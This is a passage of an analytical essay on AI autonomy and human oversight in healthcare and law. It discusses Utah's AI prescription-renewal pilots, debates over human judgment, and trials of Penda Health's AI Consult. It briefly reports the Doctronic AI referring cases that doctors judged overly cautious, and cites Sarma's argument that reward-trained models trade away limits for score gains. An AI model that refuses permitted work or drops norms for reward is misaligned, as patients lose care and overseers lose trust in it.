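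- **Case allocation:** the AI handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others alone, and the rest get both.

Only case allocation leaves some patients without a human reader. The AI-first arrangement doesn't fully prevent misplaced trust either. If the AI's summary omits an earlier cancer, the radiologist may mistake a spot on the lung for an old scar.

Under case allocation, a hospital has to choose a decision threshold, here the probability of disease below which the AI may clear a scan by itself. If the hospital takes 10,000 chest X-rays a year, the AI might clear 3,000 of them with a strict threshold and miss disease in three. With a looser threshold, it might clear 5,000 and miss disease in 25. Radiologists would have missed some of those too, so the hospital needs to know their miss rate on the same scans. It then has to decide how many extra missed diagnoses, if any, it would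 accept to save radiologists' time.

Rajpurkar and Topol don't want to automate everything, and Rajpurkar said that current evidence favours neither full integration nor complete automation. They want hospitals to run pilots that measure patient outcomes as well as accuracy and speed. They also suggest that independent bodies certify AI systems for clinical work, since the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't usually examine how a product fits into a hospital's workflow.

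### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah launched a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) describes how it works. A patient confirms their identity on a website, and a chatbot asks about their medicines and medical history. The system checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. If it finds no problem, it can renew the prescription and send it to a local pharmacy. Otherwise it transfers the patient to a Doctronic doctor.

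The pilot covers about 190 common drugs for long-term conditions. It excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The AI can't start a patient on a new drug or change a dose.

The state planned to withdraw human review in stages. In phase 1, a doctor approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In phase 2, the AI sends renewals directly and doctors check them afterwards. Accounts differ on how many they will check. Healthesystems says doctors will review every decision for the next 1,000 patients, while Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports a 10% sample. Phase 3 relies on periodic checks.

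Phase 1 originally covered the first 250 patients. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now needs 250 completed prescriptions before it can advance, and the office must approve the move.

In July 2026, doctors were still reviewing every renewal, so the published results reflect doctors' decisions on the AI's proposals. Doctronic expected to automate fully soon, but the pilot's first term ran to October 2026, and the office doesn't renew such terms automatically. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues found that healthcare systems sold as autonomous commonly work under near-total human oversight.

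### What the first results show

In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor looked at the case. At least one doctor approved 97% of the renewal recommendations. The AI referred the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, and doctors judged 31% of these referrals overly cautious.

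The 97% approval rate is biased upward because a second doctor saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so second opinions could raise the rate but never lower it. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and relied on information the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss something it had failed to ask about. The state has started an independent evaluation.

Agreement with doctors is an awkward standard for an AI, because when two doctors disagree about a renewal, it can't agree with both. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other.

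Yet a second Utah pilot, in which Legion Health's AI renews psychiatric prescriptions, has a much stricter standard. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires over 98% agreement between the AI and its reviewers on the first 250 requests and over 99% on the next 1,000, so Doctronic's 91% would fail. Legion could meet this standard because its system is excellent or because its reviewers rarely object. A better test would have doctors decide without seeing the AI's answer, then follow the patients to see who was right.

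There is little direct evidence on safety and benefit. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with doctors as minor-to-moderate risks at most. An outside team had found weaknesses that deliberate misuse could exploit, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office didn't yet have robust evidence that patients benefited.

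Doctronic's founders argue that the status quo is more dangerous, citing an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed. But one of them, Matt Pavelle, attributes only about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, a figure that includes people who can't afford the drug. Automatic renewal could prevent only some of these deaths.

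### Objections to the Utah pilot

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it launched, and in April it asked the state to suspend it. The board argued that every refill requires a new clinical assessment, because a patient may otherwise stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) refused, pointing out that a doctor was still reviewing every refill. That was a reasonable answer about the risk in April, but it doesn't apply to the later phases, when doctors would no longer review renewals in advance.

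The office's memorandum contains a better argument for those phases. In ordinary practice, a doctor covering for a colleague may approve refills from a queue with little individual review, and pharmacists in most states can supply an emergency refill from the dispensing history alone. If these are the real alternatives, it seems odd to require the AI to match an ideal consultation.

But the office accepts that this comparison has limits. A pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency doctor can examine them. Doctronic's AI has a text conversation and a list of past prescriptions. The list might show that a patient collected their tablets every month, but not that their kidneys had begun to fail. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their medical records but not require it for renewal, since a requirement would exclude many people who have no regular doctor.

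Responsibility is another problem, because every renewal goes out under a licensed doctor's name, even in the phases when no doctor sees it first. That could create the moral crumple zone Elish describes, although the company must also insure itself and patients keep their right to sue. The office found that Doctronic's terms of service said the company couldn't be liable for malpractice, and asked the company to remove the clause.

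Federal law may also matter. In ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the law professor Sara Gerke points out that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asks whether such systems are medical devices that need FDA review. The FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene in the Doctronic pilot, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

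### An AI law firm in England

Garfield.Law, an English firm, uses AI to help small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. The Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised the firm in 2025. The AI drafts letters and court documents, but takes each step only after the client approves it. The regulator said that the system would not propose case law, because language models sometimes invent precedents. Named solicitors remain accountable for the system's work.

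The client can check some of this. A plumber knows whether a customer paid the invoice and how much they still owe, but probably not whether the claim form states the right legal basis. The client's approval therefore protects against factual mistakes and unwanted lawsuits more than against legal errors.

### Choosing tasks for autonomy

Utah's office says it is less willing to test a use of AI when a wrong answer would do more harm or the harm would be harder to undo. An institution would also need to know how often the agent is wrong and whether it recognises cases it shouldn't handle.

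Rare errors take many cases to find. If an agent makes no serious errors in 250 cases, its true rate could be as high as about 1.2%. This uses the standard rule that, when no errors are seen, the upper 95% confidence limit is roughly three divided by the number of cases. After 1,250 cases without a serious error, the limit falls to 0.24%, which would still allow 240 serious errors in 100,000 renewals. Whether that's acceptable depends partly on how many errors doctors make in the same task.

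An error can be far more severe with one drug than with another that looks equally routine on a list. The state removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, from Doctronic's list. For the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, the office proposed that the AI ask about bleeding, new medicines and planned procedures before each refill, and refer the patient to a doctor if any answer was yes. It also wanted a doctor to see these patients after about 90 days and review them twice a year.

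Acne creams are a much easier case, because a patient will usually notice if a cream irritates the skin and can stop using it. In September 2026, Utah began a pilot in which Nolla Health's AI issues *first* prescriptions for them. The AI assesses photographs and the patient's answers, and can choose only from approved treatments. A doctor approves the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they are issued. For the next 500 patients, the AI prescribes alone and a doctor reviews its decisions daily. Later, a sample is checked weekly.

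The harder problem is a patient who shouldn't be in the programme at all, such as one whose "acne" is a different skin disease. An agent can have a low error rate on ordinary acne and still miss such cases. Legion's system must hand over to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy, or if the patient asks, but fixed triggers like these work only for dangers that someone foresaw. An institution could look for other gaps by secretly adding unsuitable cases and counting how many the agent passes to a person.

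The institution would have to repeat these tests when the system changes. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other founder, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals after doctors found it too cautious. The change might help patients, but agreement rates measured on the old version wouldn't show that the new one was safe.

### Does risk grow with autonomy?

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues argue that people face more risk as they give an agent more control. They describe five levels of autonomy. At the lowest, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses between set paths, selects tools or decides whether to continue. A fully autonomous agent writes and runs new code beyond the limits its developers set.

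As an agent's autonomy grows, developers lose some of their ability to contain its mistakes. If they control which functions an agent can use, they can stop it from contacting outsiders, for example, but an agent that writes its own code may find a way to do so that they didn't foresee. The paper describes a 1980 incident in which US computers falsely reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles, and people discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems.

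Supporters of role separation can accept most of this, because it is an argument for narrow scope and doesn't require a reviewer on every case. Mitchell and colleagues judge semi-autonomous systems more favourably. Doctronic's AI decides whether to renew an existing prescription or pass it to a doctor, which is much closer to choosing between set paths than to writing its own code. Even without a reviewer, it may well be less dangerous than a general agent that can change any hospital record while a tired doctor clicks "approve". The people in the missile example also had independent evidence, which a reviewer doesn't have if they see only what the AI gathered.

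This reply is persuasive only while the scope stays narrow. Utah went from renewals to first prescriptions in about eight months, and its slides for the medical board mention around 40 new pilot proposals. Oskowitz hopes that Doctronic will eventually order tests and analyse the results. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* describes a commentary by Michelle Mello of Stanford, who warns that once an institution has accepted a system, the vendor may be able to change it significantly with less scrutiny than the system faced at first.

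Spot checks will catch only some of the resulting problems. Suppose a new version wrongly renews one prescription in 200. If doctors check a random 10% of 2,000 renewals, there is a 37% chance that their sample contains none of these errors. Utah requires 250 reviewed prescriptions for each medication group, which is a sensible response to part of this problem because success with cholesterol drugs no longer counts as evidence about blood thinners.

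## The view that some judgments should stay wholly human

Some people hold that humans should make certain decisions, such as sentencing a defendant or ending a patient's treatment, however low an AI's error rate, because it matters who decides. For these decisions, they reject the assumption behind the Utah pilots that an AI may act alone once it makes few enough mistakes. Supporters defend this view for quite different reasons, which don't all apply to the same decisions.

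### What judges and doctors owe people

Suppose a judge and an AI would both sentence a man to twelve years in prison. Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that if the AI decides, the man still loses "recognition respect", the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect that people deserve simply as human moral agents. Susienka thinks this respect requires somebody to bear the moral weight of a high-stakes decision. That person has to understand what twelve years would mean for this man, endorse the sentence as their own judgment and tell him. According to Susienka, an AI can't do this because it lacks self-consciousness and doesn't share human vulnerability.

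A judge's role carries a duty to treat defendants with justice and respect, and a doctor's carries a duty to care for patients. Either would fail in that duty by merely passing on a machine's answer. This problem differs from the moral crumple zone because it arises even when the answer is right and there is nothing to blame anyone for. Susienka thinks the judge loses something too, because a judge who has to impose harsh sentences keeps facing the question of whether the law is just, while one who only reports them may stop asking.

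A human signature wouldn't satisfy Susienka, who expects that officials under pressure to be efficient will rarely override the machine and will feel little responsibility for its decisions. But the argument seems to leave room for AI advice. A doctor could read an AI's prognosis, think hard about whether to stop treatment, and then talk with the family. So the argument supports having a human make the decision more than it supports keeping AI out of the work entirely.

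Human decisions often lack recognition too. A judge who hears forty bail applications in a morning barely looks at most of the defendants. Susienka could fairly reply that those hearings are also wrong, but then a right to a human decision is worth little unless the court also gives the judge time.

The recognition people get from a human decision may also not justify a worse outcome. Suppose an AI that chose cancer treatments would save ten more patients in every thousand than doctors would. Many patients would prefer the AI's choice, and a doctor could still explain it and discuss it with them. The argument for human judgment is more persuasive in sentencing, where part of the purpose is for a community to hold someone responsible. Susienka accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option overall, and that people whom courts have treated unfairly might prefer an AI judge. Susienka thinks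 the public should decide which cases call for a right to a human decision.

Susienka also objects that AI judges people as members of a group, by their postcode or their parents' actions. That's a good objection to a risk score with a few inputs. It's less convincing against an agent that reads the whole file, and a doctor's experience is also largely knowledge of other patients.

### Options that no scale can rank

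According to the "Trichotomy Thesis", any option in a choice must be better than, worse than or exactly as good as any other, just as one parcel must be heavier than, lighter than or exactly as heavy as another. If the thesis is true, a good enough AI could in principle rank the options in every decision.

*Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?* (Kozlovski, 2023) explains why some philosophers reject the assumption that one option must be better than, worse than or equal to another. In its example, someone is choosing between a career as an accountant, which offers more financial security, and one as a musician, which offers more artistic pleasure. Neither seems better overall. If the two were equal, an extra $500 a year would make accountancy the better choice. But for many people $500 wouldn't decide the choice, so the careers weren't equal, and none of the three relations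 holds between them.

A cancer patient could face a similar choice between surgery that offers a better chance of survival but takes away their voice, and radiotherapy that preserves it. Raising the survival rate after surgery by a tenth of a percentage point probably wouldn't settle the choice.

The $500 test isn't conclusive, though. Perhaps one career is better but the person doesn't know which, and adding $500 to one wouldn't remove that doubt. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, lists this ignorance as one of four explanations of hard choices. Another is that "better" is vague, as "bald" is, so borderline cases have no definite answer. Some philosophers think that certain values can't be compared at all. Ruth Chang thinks the options can be compared but are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

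The right role for AI depends on which explanation is correct. If the patient is merely ignorant, an AI could supply information that might settle the choice, but no information will settle it if the treatments are on a par. Chang argues that the patient can then commit to one of them and so create a new reason for choosing it. Kozlovski compares such a person to an author rather than a detective, and argues that people who delegate these choices give up the power to shape who they are.

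This is a good argument for leaving the choice to the patient, but it gives less support to the doctor's authority. The argument is also awkward to apply to judges, because if two judges commit to different values, similar defendants will get different sentences. Kozlovski thinks whole societies face hard choices too, such as whether to favour the worst off or those who would benefit most. A legislature could make that commitment once, after public debate, and an AI could then apply it, so people would still choose the values without deciding every case.

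### Easy, hard and transformative choices

Villiger, a philosopher at Zurich and Oxford, asks how much an unbiased AI that drew correct conclusions from the available data could help a rational person. In an easy choice, where the person can rank the options by expected value, AI can find more options and estimate the probabilities better.

Villiger thinks AI can still help people commit to an option when their options are on a par. Someone choosing between medicine and philosophy might discuss the choice with a language model and find a reason in its text that they hadn't considered, such as wanting to take responsibility for other people's well-being. It becomes their reason once they recognise and adopt it. Simply doing what the model recommends wouldn't count as committing.

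But an AI may mistake a hard choice for an easy one. If it learns preferences from behaviour, it can't distinguish someone who committed to tennis over football from someone who always liked tennis more. Villiger suggests that developers program AI to flag a possible hard choice when the values differ in kind, neither option dominates, and the data fit several explanations equally well. A hospital's agent could then tell the cancer patient that the choice is between survival and speech, instead of ranking surgery first.

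In a transformative choice, people can't know what an outcome will be like until they live through it, and the experience may change what they value. Becoming a parent is the standard example, and major medical outcomes often qualify. Some bioethicists have proposed software that would predict an incapacitated patient's wishes from their emails and social media posts. Villiger doubts that such a tool could guide transformative choices. It would base its predictions on either other people's experience of the outcome or the patient's views about other things, and neither would be the patient's own valuation of that outcome.

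That may undervalue other people's experience. A patient would learn something useful from hearing that 80% of similar patients were glad of an operation a year later. But Villiger is right that no prediction can establish how much weight patients should give to the preferences they'd have afterwards.

### Can an optimising system follow a norm?

Sarma (2026) argues in *Agency and Architectural Limits* that today's language models can't be governed by norms. A rule forbids particular things, while a norm, such as "don't assert what you lack evidence for", also covers situations that nobody listed. On Sarma's account, a system can follow a norm only if it treats some limits as non-negotiable, whatever it could gain by crossing them, and can stop when it is about to cross one.

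Sarma thinks a common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rules out both. People rank a model's answers, a second model learns from those rankings to score answers, and training adjusts the first model to score higher. The score combines accuracy, politeness and safety. In Sarma's example, if accuracy contributes 100 points, the system will sacrifice it for 101 points of user satisfaction. The system will therefore break any limit for a large enough gain elsewhere in the score, and it moves to the next-best output when it should stop.

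If this is right, the human reviewer has to supply all the judgment about norms. Sarma predicts that time pressure will destroy that judgment, because managers will set tighter quotas as AI produces work faster. A reviewer who used to ask whether the evidence supported a diagnosis will instead check whether the report has the expected format. Sarma argues that the reviewer will then have become an optimiser too, with the goal of clearing the queue. As the AI's output looks more authoritative, reviewers will relax, and managers will see work moving smoothly and raise the quotas again. Sarma thinks institutions can reverse the decline by using the time AI saves for deeper checking.

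The prediction about reviewers is plausible, but the theory doesn't establish it. Sarma calls the argument "constitutive rather than empirical", meaning that it concerns what norm-following must consist of. Only evidence from workplaces can show what radiologists with three minutes per scan will do. Some might check only the format, while others might concentrate on the riskiest scans or refuse the quota. Tight quotas could also make reviews superficial even if the AI followed norms perfectly.

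The claim about AI is also open to doubt. A training process that maximises a score doesn't necessarily produce a system that maximises it. Sarma makes much the same point about people, arguing that evolution selected for reproductive success but produced minds that work by their own internal logic. Something similar could be true of a language model, which normally generates text without consulting the score used in training. Sarma also holds that observation can show that a system lacks the capacity to follow norms but can never prove that the system has it. Yet when people break norms, Sarma treats this as a failure to use a capacity they still have. The argument therefore holds AI, but not people, to a standard of proof that observation can never meet.

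Institutions can also add a gate that stops the agent. Sarma counts this as external management, since the AI still doesn't follow the norm itself. That difference might not matter to a patient whom the gate protects from a fatal dose. But gates such as the fixed triggers in Legion's prescribing system can't cover every danger, which is a practical reason to keep a person involved whether or not Sarma is right about optimisation.

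### What institutions could lose

In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, Hartzog and Silbey (2025) focus on what happens to a court or university that hands many of its decisions to AI, more than on any single decision. They argue that AI erodes expertise, cuts decision-making short and isolates people from one another. For example, a new employee learns what their predecessor knew and adapts it to new circumstances. An institution that gives the job to an AI loses this process, even if the AI's answers are right.

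Decision-making is cut short when nobody can reflect or object. If an insurer's AI decides which medical bills to cover, a patient may learn only that their costs have gone up. People can't challenge or improve a rule they can't see. Hartzog and Silbey also describe Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who disobeyed orders by not reporting an apparent American missile launch, which turned out to be a system error. They doubt that an AI, with nothing at stake, would ever challenge its superiors as Petrov did.

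Their conclusion that AI is "a death sentence for civic institutions" goes well beyond their evidence, which is largely social theory and individual examples. Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, replied by asking what they were comparing AI with. Someone who can't afford a lawyer may have to choose between imperfect help from AI and no help. Paul Horwitz, who reviewed the exchange for the online law journal Jotwell in 2026, adds that commitment to institutional roles and rules was weakening before AI arrived. AI may be accelerating that decline.

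The point about expertise is more modest and easier to act on. A hospital could reserve, say, one scan in five for junior radiologists to read without AI, so that it still has people who can notice when the AI is wrong. This would keep some work for humans without requiring a human to decide every case.

### When nobody is sure what is right

Judges sometimes know all the relevant facts and still don't know what they ought to do. Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, calls this normative uncertainty and argues that it weakens popular arguments both for and against AI judges.

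Opponents of AI judges often say that a machine can't give reasons that match how it reached its decision. Cox replies that a conscientious human judge often doesn't either. Suppose a judge thinks that a strict reading of a law is probably correct, but that applying it would cause a terrible injustice if it were wrong. The judge might sensibly choose the lenient reading because of the stakes, then write an opinion that defends it on its merits without mentioning this reasoning. This is a problem for the claim that people should decide because they can explain themselves, but not for Susienka's argument, which doesn't depend on explanations.

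Cox argues that supporters of AI judges assume somebody knows what a "better" decision is. They often say that people are entitled only to the better decision, whoever makes it. Developers of a conventional AI have to fix its objective in advance for thousands of cases, while a judge can decide one case and leave the next open. Cox calls how much someone decides at once the "scope of choice". A broad scope probably suits self-driving cars, which have no time to deliberate. Courts may need a narrower one, because a new case can expose a flaw in a principle that seemed right in the last one.

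Cox nevertheless thinks machines may help with normative judgment. A language model can point out weak reasoning or show a judge that two principles will conflict. Judge Deahl of the District of Columbia Court of Appeals has already used ChatGPT to test his intuitions about what counts as common knowledge. Newer systems that ask about people's objectives, instead of assuming them, might even suit courts if they stay in conversation with people. Cox also warns that a flattering AI could make judges overconfident, that their skills could fade, and that the conversations might waste time.

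On this account, some of AI's most valuable help may be with openly moral questions, which many people would keep away from it. Cox and Villiger both give good reasons for people to make the final choice themselves, but little reason for them to deliberate without AI.

### Where the four views part

Evidence can't settle whether the state owes a defendant a human judge. But much of the disagreement between the four views turns on questions that trials, court records and workplace studies can help answer:

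- Does a professional working with AI do better than either would alone? If AI alone does better, review needs a justification other than accuracy.
- Can reviewers tell the AI's good advice from its bad advice, and will they still be able to after years of relying on it?
- Does making a named person responsible get the work checked, or does it mainly determine who takes the blame?
- Can people check results as fast as agents produce them? If they can't, institutions must slow the agents down, check less or find cheaper ways to check.
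- What does an approval rest on? An engineer who signs off a design may have repeated the calculation, tested a prototype or simply trusted the agent's log.
- Can a proposal be free of value judgments? If a warning threshold or a list of options already contains them, the person who decides last hasn't made all the choices that matter.

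## In medicine, does a clinician with AI do better than either alone?

The view that a professional should decide is partly a claim about accuracy, which medical researchers can test by randomly assigning who gets the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, distinguish "augmentation", where a person with AI does better than a person alone, from "synergy", where the pair also does better than the AI alone. A hospital deciding whether to buy an AI tool needs evidence of augmentation, but it needs evidence of synergy if its reason for having a clinician review everything the tool proposes is accuracy.

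Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments from medicine and other fields. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* (2026) gives these differences as 0.64 and 0.23 standard deviations. On a test where scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, that would be about 6 points above people alone and 2 points below the better of the two. The shortfall was larger in tasks that involved making a decision.

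This is a demanding comparison, since a hospital may not know in advance whether its clinicians or its AI will do better. The experiments also predate today's models, but later medical trials fit the pattern fairly well. Clinicians usually make better decisions with AI than without it, but where researchers have tested AI alone, there is little sign that clinicians with AI do better.

### How AI Consult works

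Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a supervised internship. The officer often has no senior colleague to ask. AI Consult checks the officer's work during the visit. It comments on the record but doesn't plan or act, so it is simpler than an agent.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how a check works. It starts when the officer finishes typing in one of five fields of the electronic record (main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines) and moves on. The record software then sends OpenAI's GPT-4o everything the officer has entered so far, without the patient's identity, along with instructions that describe Penda's clinics, summarise the relevant guidelines and give examples of problems of each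 severity. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.

Green means no concerns, and the officer sees only a tick. Yellow means a moderate concern, and the officer can open the message or ignore it. Red means a possible danger to the patient, and the officer must acknowledge a pop-up before continuing, but can still leave the decision as it was. If the officer changes the entry, the check runs again and may return a different colour.

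Officers had to press a button to run an earlier version of Penda's tool, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. Penda also tested a check that ran when the officer sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. Because the early version interrupted officers too often, Penda also adjusted the threshold for red, which is partly a value judgment. Missing vital signs trigger a red alert, but many gaps in the patient's history don't.

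In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought that a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. The tool showed a yellow alert about his raised heart rate, with an instruction to check his heart. Through her stethoscope she heard a whooshing sound, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. The tool, which uses GPT-4o, couldn't have listened to the boy's chest, and Njeri says she would have missed the problem without the alert. This looks like synergy, but one case can't show how often it happens. Njeri finds the tool's recommendations helpful about half the time.

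### Fewer errors in the notes

Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to 15 Penda clinics between January and April 2025. About half of the officers in each clinic had AI Consult. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had used the tool. After a first month of getting used to it, officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, or one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14.

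The result calls for caution, partly because OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. Pairs of physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error, although random disagreement would tend to hide a real difference rather than create one. A more serious concern is that the raters saw only the written record. Officers with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may have been in the writing rather than the care.

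The tool's benefit depended heavily on how officers responded to its alerts. AI Consult also ran silently for the comparison group, which let Penda count how often each group finished a visit with a red problem unresolved. At the start, both groups did so in 35% to 40% of visits, so the alerts were changing little. Penda then fixed technical faults, coached officers individually and showed them how their rates compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. The reduction in treatment errors was only 4% in the first month, which could have been chance.

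Coaching of this kind could teach officers to write whatever turns the light green, but there is some evidence that they also learned medicine from it. The share of visits in which the *first* check came back red fell from 45% to 35% in the group with the tool and hardly changed in the group without it.

### No clear benefit to patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports on a randomised trial that began at Penda four days after that study ended. In the trial, 103 clinical officers treated 9,691 patients with or without AI Consult. Research assistants who didn't know which group each patient was in phoned the patients 3 and 14 days later. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned hospital care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis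 or death.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of the others. But after the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77). The adjustment probably matters so much because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. At the Kawangware clinic, for example, 329 patients saw an officer with the tool and only 24 saw one without it. If some clinics have sicker patients or record more failures, the raw percentages partly reflect differences between clinics.

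Even the adjusted result wasn't statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the data fit anything from a large benefit to a slight harm. The best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

The trial did confirm that the written record improved. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the notes and the treatment plan were each about 70% higher with the tool. Prescribing changed less. Officers with the tool gave antibiotics to feverish patients about as often as those without it.

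### Why both results can be true

The 2025 study measured mistakes in the record, but most mistakes in primary care don't make a patient worse within two weeks. For example, a child with a cold who gets a needless antibiotic will usually recover anyway. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's authors, says many primary care patients have conditions that clear up by themselves, so even a real improvement in clinical reasoning may change outcomes very little.

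A rough calculation shows how small the effect could be. One fewer treatment error in every 14 visits is about 72 fewer per 1,000. If one in 30 of those errors would have caused a treatment failure within 14 days, the tool would prevent 2.4 failures per 1,000 patients. Agweyu and colleagues designed their trial to detect a fall from 20 failures per 1,000 to 10, so it would almost certainly have missed a fall of 2.4. A fall that small could still be well worth having, because the model costs only about four cents per patient.

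Patients' behaviour is also an imperfect measure of good care. In the 2025 study, patients whose medicines the raters judged inappropriate were less likely to seek care elsewhere than patients who received only appropriate medicines (7.9% versus 12.3%). This is presumably because some of them had wanted the antibiotic.

The two studies also differed in ways that could have made the tool look less effective in the trial. Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives to use it, whereas the best results in 2025 came after intensive coaching. Officers in both groups worked in the same clinics and could learn from each other. Some officers in the trial's comparison group may also have used AI Consult in the earlier study and remembered what it taught them.

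None of this shows that patients benefited. The trial makes a large benefit unlikely, at least over two weeks in clinics that already audit their officers' work. It had too few patients to rule out rare harms. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the comparison group died or went into hospital, and the reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool.

### What officers did with the red alerts

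Agweyu and colleagues also asked the family physicians to review 1,000 red alerts from the trial. The physicians rated the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 49.4% of cases, mostly so in 42.4%, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%. They were neutral about the rest.

Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The physicians thought the officer's response was justified in only 28.4% of cases.

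Some of the unjustified responses were refusals of good advice. Officers refused 232 of the 1,000 pieces of advice, but the physicians had rated only 82 as neutral or worse, so officers refused at least 150 that the physicians considered safe and appropriate. Refusals can account for at most 232 of the 716 unjustified responses. At least 289 must have come from officers who followed part of the advice, perhaps by ordering a recommended test but keeping a drug the model had flagged.

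If the physicians were right, the officers' judgment often made things worse once a red alert had appeared. This weakens the case for having AI propose and a professional decide, because the officers had the final say. They weren't necessarily careless, since an officer who sees five or six patients an hour may not have time to act on every point. Officers also know things that a reviewer may not, such as whether the patient can pay for a test. In the 2025 survey, one officer complained that the tool kept flagging injections even when the notes showed that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down.

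Nor do the figures show that AI Consult should act alone. Its advice often asks for something only a person can do, such as measuring a child's breathing again. A review of red alerts also can't reveal the problems for which the tool raised no alert. In the 2025 study, physicians found treatment errors in 34% of the visits they rated where the tool's last word on treatment was green. (The figure was 68% where it was red, so the colours do carry information.)

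In 2025, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after seeing an officer in the group without the tool. The tool had been running in the background and had raised several red alerts, but the officer couldn't see them. In the group with the tool, an infant died that year after alerts had recommended oxygen. This was early in the rollout, when red alerts didn't always appear properly, and it is unclear whether the officer saw the alerts.

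### Trials that also tested AI alone

Neither Penda study had a group in which AI made the decisions, so they can't show whether a clinician with AI does better than either alone. Two trials of diagnosis from written cases come closer to testing this.

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 US physicians had an hour to work through up to six cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their normal resources. Graders awarded points for plausible diagnoses, evidence for and against each one, the final diagnosis and sensible next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

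Access to GPT-4 barely helped the physicians, even though it outperformed them on these cases. One likely reason is that the researchers had carefully developed the instructions they gave GPT-4, while the physicians had to work out their own. At the time of the study, in late 2023, more than a quarter of the physicians had used such a model at most once.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this by changing how the clinician and the AI worked together. The experiment ran in the winter of 2024–25 with 70 physicians and the same six cases. Their version of GPT-4 analysed each case independently, compared its analysis with the physician's, and listed where they agreed and disagreed. Some physicians saw the AI's analysis before giving their own answer, and others saw it afterwards.

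Physicians averaged 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% using conventional resources. AI alone averaged 87%, but the gap between it and the physicians who used it wasn't statistically significant. This is good evidence that AI helps physicians on written cases, but no evidence that physicians with AI do better than AI alone.

The new way of working probably explains much of the improvement over Goh and colleagues' result, because GPT-4 alone scored about the same in both trials. But the physicians in the later trial had more experience with chatbots. The 75% baseline came from the first answers of the physicians who saw the AI second. Their later answers benefited from both the AI and another look at the case, and the trial can't separate the two effects.

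AI made some answers worse. Among physicians who saw the AI's output second, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. That may be a net benefit, but a hospital would want to know how dangerous the new mistakes were.

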